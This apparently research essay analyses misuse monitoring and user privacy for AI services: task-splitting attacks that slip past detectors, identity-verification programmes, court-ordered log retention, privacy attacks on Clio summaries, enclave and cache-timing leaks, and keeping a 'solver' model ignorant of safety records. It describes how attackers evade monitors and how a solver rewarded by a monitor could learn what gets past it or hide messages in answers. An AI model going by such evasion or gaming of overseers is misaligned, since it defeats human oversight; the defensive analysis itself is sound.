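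No one knows how many twins exist in real traffic. The benchmark's tasks are synthetic programming exercises, and language models wrote the harmless twins. Of the 262 tasks that could be completed in pieces, the main experiment kept only the 91 for which every piece had at least ten working twins. Those numbers therefore reflect how many variants the software produced, not how many people would ask for them. The researchers present their results as evidence about how detection fails and do not estimate how often it would fail in a real service.

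Detectors stop far more attacks when each attack request has few twins. On the unfamiliar tasks, with one twin for each attack request, the running summary cut the attacker's success to about 40% and the ledger of neutral descriptions cut it to 65%. With between eleven and twelve twins for each, every detector within the limits let at least 99.4% of attacks through.

This largely explains why Brown and colleagues got better results by comparing accounts. Few of the routine conversations in their test asked for anything an attacker would want, so the attackers had few similar conversations to hide among. The attackers also reused tricks under several user names, which left traces, whereas the proof assumes an attacker who leaves none. Real attackers are often less careful than that, and a record can catch those who are careless. Brown and colleagues accept that someone who works very hard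 to disguise a task can still hide it.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time, mixed the copying requests with requests from unrelated customers, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. Anthropic still linked the accounts through network addresses, shared payment methods, synchronised timing and other information about the requests, and traced some of them to particular researchers.

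But the laboratories sent more than 16 million requests, an average of nearly 700 per account, and thousands of them were variations on a few themes. A pattern that large is hard to hide. The burglar sends only three requests, on unrelated subjects, which are much harder to connect. Many of the clues also came from payments and network addresses, which a provider can keep without keeping the text of conversations.

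### What an extra identity costs

The obvious remedy is to make new identities hard to obtain. Sun and colleagues list payments, rate limits and reputation among the measures that could work, because they add something the log alone can't provide.

Identities are currently very cheap. Many websites ask new users to enter a code sent to a phone number, and an industry sells these codes from banks of SIM cards. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of their prices across more than 500 sites. In the year to July 2025, the average price of one verification was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buying one requires photo identification.

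At those prices the burglar's three accounts cost 78 cents in the United States and just under $15 in Japan. Some purchases fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large supplier and more than 90% with another. The index covers social networks, shops and apps generally, and an AI company that also requires a payment card or a subscription is harder to fool. Still, requiring a phone number does little to stop someone who needs only a few accounts.

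Raising the price of an account works much better against large operations than small ones. If each new account required a $100 deposit, a network of 24,000 accounts would need $2.4 million and would lose some of it with each ban. The burglar would need only $300, and might well get it back because the provider could not detect any broken rule. An honest user who couldn't spare $100 would have to go without. A deposit large enough to deter someone planning a valuable crime would exclude many people with innocent purposes, such as planning a delivery round.

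Privacy-preserving credentials could help if each person could obtain only one. An attacker would then need a real person for every extra identity, and the provider wouldn't need to know anybody's name. Whoever issues the credentials would have the difficult job of making sure that nobody gets two.

### Controlling where the answer goes

Sun and colleagues also suggest restricting what people can do with answers, for example by running them in a closed environment or limiting tool access. These restrictions would apply when someone tries to combine the pieces.

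Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, approved organisations get fewer refusals when they use Claude for security work. A security firm needs separate approval to use that access on behalf of its clients. Under one arrangement, the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Under another, the client uses a defensive product but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products in which outside customers write their own prompts.

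These rules keep the pieces inside an organisation that somebody has checked. They suit work that results in an action, such as repairing a program, because the client can receive the repair without the analysis behind it. They don't suit the burglar's requests well, because a route is useful only to someone who knows it, and the provider can't take it back afterwards. A solver for formal problems will mostly produce answers like the route, although a company could sometimes send one directly to a dispatch system or a machine without showing it to the person who asked.

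### Asking who someone is before answering

Verified-access programmes ask users to prove who they are at the start, which could in principle let a provider keep less of what they say later.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to repair them or from someone who wants to break in. OpenAI concluded in February that it couldn't reliably tell these users apart by what they asked, and began to base some access on identity and other evidence of trust. By April it was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) calls for "strong KYC and identity verification". KYC refers to the "know your customer" checks that banks carry out.

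TechRadar reported that Anthropic was introducing identity checks at about the same time. Both companies now run programmes with several levels of access, and OpenAI's is called Daybreak.

| | Daybreak | Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Can apply for the lower level | Can apply for the lowest of three levels |
| Organisations | Can apply for both levels | Can apply for all three, with limits of 75 and 25 users at the upper two |
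| Evidence | Identity checks and a description of the work, with more on request | Photo identification, or business registration as well for organisations, and professional evidence for offensive testing |
| Serving outside customers | Not allowed | Only with separate approval |
| Keeping conversations | A separate question, but approval doesn't bring zero retention by default | Required by default, with exemptions for some organisations |

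The evidence Anthropic wants for offensive testing is a much bigger obstacle than a phone number. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation has to show that it registered as a business at least a year ago, employs at least two certified testers, and has done real work in the past twelve months. An attacker who lost that identity would need another year to build a new one. OpenAI has made existing identities harder to share. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual members have needed a passkey tied to a physical device since 1 September 2026, so a borrowed password is no longer enough.

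Knowing who users are has not so far replaced keeping a record of what they do. In April, OpenAI said that it might restrict its more permissive models for customers with zero data retention, because it could not see how they used them. Anthropic turned such customers away altogether in an earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*. The companies wanted to know both who their riskiest users were and what those users were doing.

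Anthropic and OpenAI have since relaxed their retention rules a little. Organisations that already have an exemption from Anthropic's rule can now join its programme and keep zero retention for their internal work. OpenAI lets approved organisations use its specialised GPT-6 Cyber model with zero retention if they set up Private Safety Processing, so OpenAI's software still compares their requests. These customers come closest to an arrangement in which the provider checks identity first and then keeps less content. But the provider has examined these organisations closely, so it was least likely to need their records.

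The idea could do more if combined with the ban on one piece of each task. A provider could refuse the least popular piece of every harmful task to strangers but allow it to anyone who had passed an identity check. In the benchmark with 11,393 harmless twins, the ban alone blocks 17.54% of them. If nine in ten of the honest people affected passed the check, that would fall to about 1.75%, and the provider wouldn't have to store any conversations. The solver would get no information from the check, since the provider could run it before the translator wrote the problem.

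This relies entirely on the identity check. An attacker who passed it could collect every piece, and no record would reveal it later. Keeping a ledger of labels for verified users would be safer, and it would be much more useful than a ledger for throwaway accounts. But verified users lose their anonymity, even if zero retention keeps their conversations private. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an outside company, Persona, holds the identity document and the selfie, and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

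Three friends with genuine passports can also ask for one piece each, and the provider's log will look just as it did in Barton. Identity checks still make the attack more difficult, because recruiting accomplices is much harder than buying phone numbers and any of them might reveal the plan. The checks don't help if someone with one passport opens an account at each of three AI companies, which is the same problem as several translators keeping separate ledgers. Anthropic says it shares technical signs of large copying campaigns with other laboratories, but that is different from sharing a list of everyone who has asked for a delivery route.

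These programmes also depend on users having a profession that can be checked. Security testers have certificates, employers and published work, and there are few enough of them for a company to review, although Anthropic's reviews for its middle level already take longer than its two-week target. The innocent users whose requests look like the burglar's are couriers, florists and people planning a staff rota. To check them all, a provider would have to ask almost everyone for identification, and it still couldn't pick out the burglar from a genuine driving licence.

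## Does a record kept for safety stay private and away from the solver?

Even when a record helps catch attackers, the provider has to stop other people from using it for other purposes. A court, thief or curious employee who reads the record harms user privacy, but most known leaks would not reveal anything to the solver.

### A court order that stopped deletion

The clearest example of a record being kept beyond its original purpose is a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over their use of its articles, and other news organisations joined later. They wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence, but OpenAI was deleting some of them, as it had promised its users.

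In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI replied that many privacy laws provide for such deletions. By May it still hadn't said whether it would preserve the chats without an order. Wang's order of 13 May, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), directed the company to keep all output it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

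According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and developers who used OpenAI's models without zero data retention, but not the Enterprise and Edu plans. Customers with zero data retention were also unaffected, because OpenAI had stored nothing of theirs to preserve.

The developers' data is the closest thing here to a safety record, because OpenAI normally keeps it for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September, 136 days after the order. By then a 30-day log could have grown to 166 days, including the 30 days already in it when the order arrived. A similar order would extend a translator's 14-day ledger to 150 days.

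OpenAI still stores a limited set of data from April to September 2025, even after the order ended. The set excludes conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI says that only a small legal and security team can open this data, and only to meet legal obligations. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, notes that OpenAI must also keep data from accounts that the Times has flagged.

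### What the news organisations received

OpenAI handed over conversations from an older set that no court had ordered it to keep. The Times first asked for 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). The plaintiffs later asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million with personal details removed. The sample covered consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample left out deleted and temporary chats, so this demand did not expose conversations that users had already deleted.

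In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Stein upheld that order on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that the court thought even conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' articles could help to decide whether OpenAI's use of those articles was fair. The court also reasoned that it didn't have to choose the least intrusive method and that users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily. Wang considered privacy sufficiently protected by the size of the sample, the removal of personal details and a protective order limiting how the lawyers could use the data.

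Most of these chats were not safety records, but that reasoning would not have excluded a safety record relevant to a case. OpenAI later complied, and its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material. It also notes that Anthropic was willing to produce five million conversations in another case.

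Removing personal details may do little to protect privacy. Pham and colleagues could sometimes match anonymous conversations to the people who wrote them, and removing names made almost no difference. Removing details can also spoil the evidence. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, reports a complaint that OpenAI had removed so much that the sample was unusable.

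Random sampling protects people better because it breaks up their histories. If OpenAI had sampled one in a thousand of its tens of billions of conversation logs, the chance of the sample including all three of the burglar's requests would have been one in a billion. A patient's related questions would have been just as hard to find together. But someone with 500 conversations would still have had a 39% chance of at least one appearing in the sample.

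According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce another 88 million conversations from before it had a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing copyrighted books and articles. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as "recently discovered". A company can't reliably delete records it has lost track of, which is worrying for anyone relying on a promise of deletion.

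O'Brien and Noveck (2026) report in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* that in July the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for what they call two years of false statements about its ability to search its logs. The organisations say an OpenAI engineer's testimony revealed a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations, which the company had used internally to assess how far it had infringed other authors' rights. If the organisations' allegations are true, OpenAI had found a second use for its users' conversations before the Times sued.

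### Summaries that expose one person

A provider might try to avoid these problems by keeping summaries of what groups of users do and deleting the conversations. Anthropic's system for producing such summaries, introduced as Clio and now called Anthropic Insights, works in four steps.

1. A small language model describes what the user asked for in each conversation, and leaves out personal details.
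2. The system groups similar descriptions and discards any group that is too small, for example one with fewer than 50 conversations.
3. A larger model writes a title and a two-sentence summary for each remaining group.
4. Another model scores each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and the system removes those that score 1 or 2.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether an outsider could use the summaries to learn about one person. The imagined attacker knows a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the patient's disease. The attacker can read the published summaries and can also have conversations with the AI model that are designed to influence the summary of the patient's group.

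The researchers ran their own copy of Clio with four families of models. They mixed invented conversations from 100 patients into 1,000 real ones from a public collection. The attacker could decline to answer when the summaries didn't reveal a disease.

| Models running the copy of Clio | Patients for whom the attacker gave an answer | Share of those answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
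| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The 65% figure comes from models that Clio's instructions were not written for. The 17% for Claude models is a better guide to the real system, though it also comes from a small collection. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the copy running on Claude models exposed 26% of patients among 1,000 other conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Anthropic would normally run Clio on millions of conversations. Still, a low average doesn't protect every patient, and the attacker learned the disease of two in a hundred with certainty.

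Across the four families, 163 summaries revealed a patient's disease, and the model that checked privacy in the last step flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top score, often on the grounds that age, gender and symptoms are too general to identify anyone. Each detail may be general, but together they pointed to one patient.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told the researchers it was working on better filtering and tighter access. In August 2026 it began a pilot that let outside researchers run studies with the system, and it published the summaries. It also commissioned an outside audit, whose testers could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider an attacker who plants conversations, as their attack requires. Planting enough of them in Anthropic's real traffic might take millions of conversations, but the copying campaigns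 that Anthropic has described were on that scale.

Differential privacy helped more than the checking model did. The researchers tried the attack on Urania, a similar system that adds random noise. With Claude models and ε set to 25, the attacker's accuracy fell from 100% to 48%. But the formal guarantee at that setting is extremely weak, because it allows one conversation to change the probability of a result by a factor of *e*²⁵, or about 72 billion. A stricter setting would protect people better but make the summaries less useful, and they already lose a lot of detail at ε = 25.

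Group summaries would make a poor safety record anyway, since Clio would discard a group as small as the burglar's three requests. The result matters more for monitors that compare several users' conversations and write an alert in ordinary language, because an attacker might be able to plant text that makes the alert reveal what someone else said. OpenAI's alerts to its own staff contain only a category and a severity, so they could reveal much less.

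### What it takes to open an enclave

The sealed monitor described earlier keeps its record in an enclave so that the provider's staff can't read it. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that defeats the latest enclaves from Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek reports that the equipment costs less than $1,000, and that the attack also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on Intel and AMD processors.

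The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of the core of its operating system. With both, the attack takes about three minutes, according to Briefly's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. It lets the attacker steal the keys that a machine uses to prove what software it is running. A user's device could then accept a false proof and send its requests to a machine that doesn't protect them.

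Intel and AMD published advisories, but SC Media reports that neither plans to fix the problem. *πCreds* (2026) notes that vendors don't count physical attacks among the threats their enclaves are meant to stop. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that enclaves are designed to resist other software, so anyone relying on one has to separately assess the place where the machine is kept.

That limit is sensible for a bank worried about hackers on the internet, but much less satisfactory here. The sealed monitor is supposed to keep out the provider, and whoever runs the data centre has both kinds of access. If the provider rents its machines, users have to trust the cloud company instead. An enclave still protects users from an employee who has only a password, but only guards, cameras and contracts protect them from the people who look after the servers.

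Some attacks don't require physical access. According to Unmitigated Risk, Google found a weakness in February 2025 in how AMD processors check updates to their internal code, which could let someone load a malicious update. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) warns that a program sharing a machine with an enclave may be able to observe patterns in how a language model uses memory.

Designers can also weaken the protection to save time. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, broke designs that put only part of a model in an enclave and reuse secret values to speed up the rest. They recovered the secrets of one layer in about six minutes. Those designs protect a company's model from the owner of the device it runs on, so the result is only weak evidence about the privacy of users' conversations. Providers also have little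 reason to take this shortcut. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that full protection on Nvidia's chips slows a small model by less than 7% and a large one by almost nothing.

In the sealed monitor, a machine with stolen keys could also pass the check that releases the key to the stored record, exposing a month of conversations at once. This would be a disaster for user privacy but would not affect the solver unless the thief showed it the record.

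### A stateless service with a cache

A service can reveal earlier requests even if it keeps no log. When a language model reads a long prompt, the provider can save the intermediate calculations in a cache. If another request begins with the same text, the model can reuse them to start answering sooner, without changing the answer. The faster start can reveal that an earlier request began with that text.

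If customers share a cache, response speed can reveal what others have sent. A user could guess how someone else's request begins, send that text, and see whether the answer starts unusually quickly. Each attempt reveals only whether somebody recently sent text that begins the same way, but that could be enough to confirm a suspicion about a particular document. The usual remedy is to give each customer a separate cache, although colleagues who share one could still learn about each other's requests.

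A translator and solver would each have a cache. The translator's would contain what users typed, so a leak from it would harm their privacy but give the solver no information. The solver's would contain formal problems. The solver would normally get no information from this cache, because it gets the same results whether the calculations are saved or new. But if it had a clock and a problem's arrival time, it could infer from a quick start that someone had recently sent a similar problem. This information about its past use would break the noninterference condition if timing counts as part of what the solver can observe.

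A program that shuffles each problem before the solver receives it would remove most of this risk. Two shuffled copies of the same table of distances would almost never begin with the same long run of numbers, so the cache would seldom find a match. The provider would lose most of the time that caching saves, but it could still cache the fixed instructions that come before every problem, which reveal nothing about anyone because they are the same for everybody.

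### Training on flagged requests

Conversations that a monitor flags are good examples for training a better monitor, such as the classifier that Anthropic began building after the extortion case. This is a reasonable use of a safety record, but it weakens the promise to keep records only briefly, because deleting a conversation after 30 days doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

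Whether this threatens solver ignorance depends on which model the provider trains. The next table is an inference from the two-model design.

| What the provider does with flagged requests | Does anything reach the solver? |
|---|---|
| Trains the monitor on them | No, if the monitor's verdicts never influence the solver's training |
| Trains the translator on them | No, unless engineers later use the translator or its output to build a solver |
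| Trains the solver to refuse the formal problems in them | Yes, because the solver has to learn what its overseers consider suspicious |
| Rewards the solver for answers that the monitor accepts | Yes, because the solver learns what gets past the monitor |

The last row describes the most dangerous case, because it can happen without anyone giving the solver a conversation. A monitor trained on users' requests contains information about those users and about the people who reviewed the requests. If engineers then use the monitor's verdicts as a reward, the solver can learn from thousands of small corrections what its judges will accept, which is what Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to prevent.

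Existing promises don't cover that route well. OpenAI said the preservation order left its training rules unchanged, including the setting that lets consumers choose whether the company may train on their chats. Anthropic's original 30-day rule for its strongest models limited who could read the records but didn't mention training. Rules like these govern whose data a company may use, whereas a solver would need a rule about which signals may reach it, including signals from people who have agreed to share their conversations.

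Keeping the record out of training would also achieve little if the solver learned the same things elsewhere. Anthropic publishes accounts of the misuse it detects, and a solver trained on ordinary web text could learn from them. The precaution makes sense only for a solver trained on restricted material, such as the science and mathematics in Hubinger's STEM AI.

### Changing the solver after an alert

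Operators can pass information to the solver without training it on any record. Suppose engineers read the alerts each week and then choose the best of eight versions of the solver. Each choice can convey at most 3 bits, so a year of choices can convey at most 156 bits. At the earlier guess of a tenth of a bit per problem, that is as much as the solver would learn about people from 1,560 stored problems. The real amount would probably be much smaller, but most of it would be about what the engineers find acceptable.

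Most alerts don't require a change to the solver. If someone uses the service to plan burglaries, the provider can close the account or add a combination to the translator's list of harmful tasks. It can also switch the solver off for a week while it investigates. A stateless solver can't detect the gap as long as its input doesn't include the date.

An alert about the solver's own behaviour, such as hiding messages in its answers, is the difficult case. The engineers have to correct the solver itself, because adjusting the translator would not be enough. They can avoid using customers' requests by reproducing the fault with computer-generated problems and retraining the solver on those. The solver may still learn that its overseers can detect this kind of fault, but keeping it completely ignorant of them would mean never correcting it, which would be much worse.

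### Which safeguards depend on a promise

Tetali argues that technical protections give stronger guarantees than policy alone. Most safeguards that providers offer combine the two, and the law can support or override them.

| Safeguard | What it rests on | Effect on user privacy | Effect on solver ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short window | Contract, supported by data-protection law | Limits what a thief or a court can find, until a court suspends it | Leaves less material for engineers to train on |
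| Deletion | Contract beforehand and technology afterwards; law may require or forbid it | Very strong once it has happened | Removes the record, but not what a model has learned from it |
| Customer keys | Technology, with a contract about when the provider's software may use them | Keeps the provider's staff out | Little, if software with access to the key also supplies training data |
| Tamper-evident access log | Technology for the log, contract for what happens next | Exposes improper reading after the event | Can expose a training run that opened the record, if it covers programs as well as people |
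| Ban on training use | Contract or company policy | Prevents one kind of reuse | The main protection |
| Outside audit | Contract | Depends on which attacks the auditors try | Can test whether the ban is working |

Deletion has the best evidence for keeping records private. The preservation order did not cover customers with zero retention, and the sample of 20 million chats did not include those that people had already deleted. The short retention window protected less, because one order suspended it for more than four months, although OpenAI had already deleted everything older. Privacy law did not help in May 2025, because the order expressly covered data that such laws might have required OpenAI to delete.

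If the customer held the encryption keys, a court could still obtain the record, but it would probably have to go to the customer for a readable copy. A customer such as a bank might prefer that, because it would know about the demand and could contest it.

To keep the solver ignorant of the record, a ban on training use is more important than any of these. A provider can enforce the ban by keeping the record on separate machines and never giving the training system a key. Then an engineer can't add the record to a training set by accident, and one who tries to do so deliberately has to get past a control that leaves a trace in the access log.

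An outside auditor could also test the ban. Suppose the auditor secretly adds 1,000 invented problems to the record, each with two equally good answers, and tosses a coin to decide which answer to store. The auditor later gives the same problems to the solver. If the solver has never trained on the record, it should match about 500 of the stored answers, and usually between 470 and 530. A score of 600 or more would happen by chance less than once in a billion tests, so it would be very strong evidence that someone had broken the ban. The test would not catch engineers who had read the alerts and adjusted the solver by hand.
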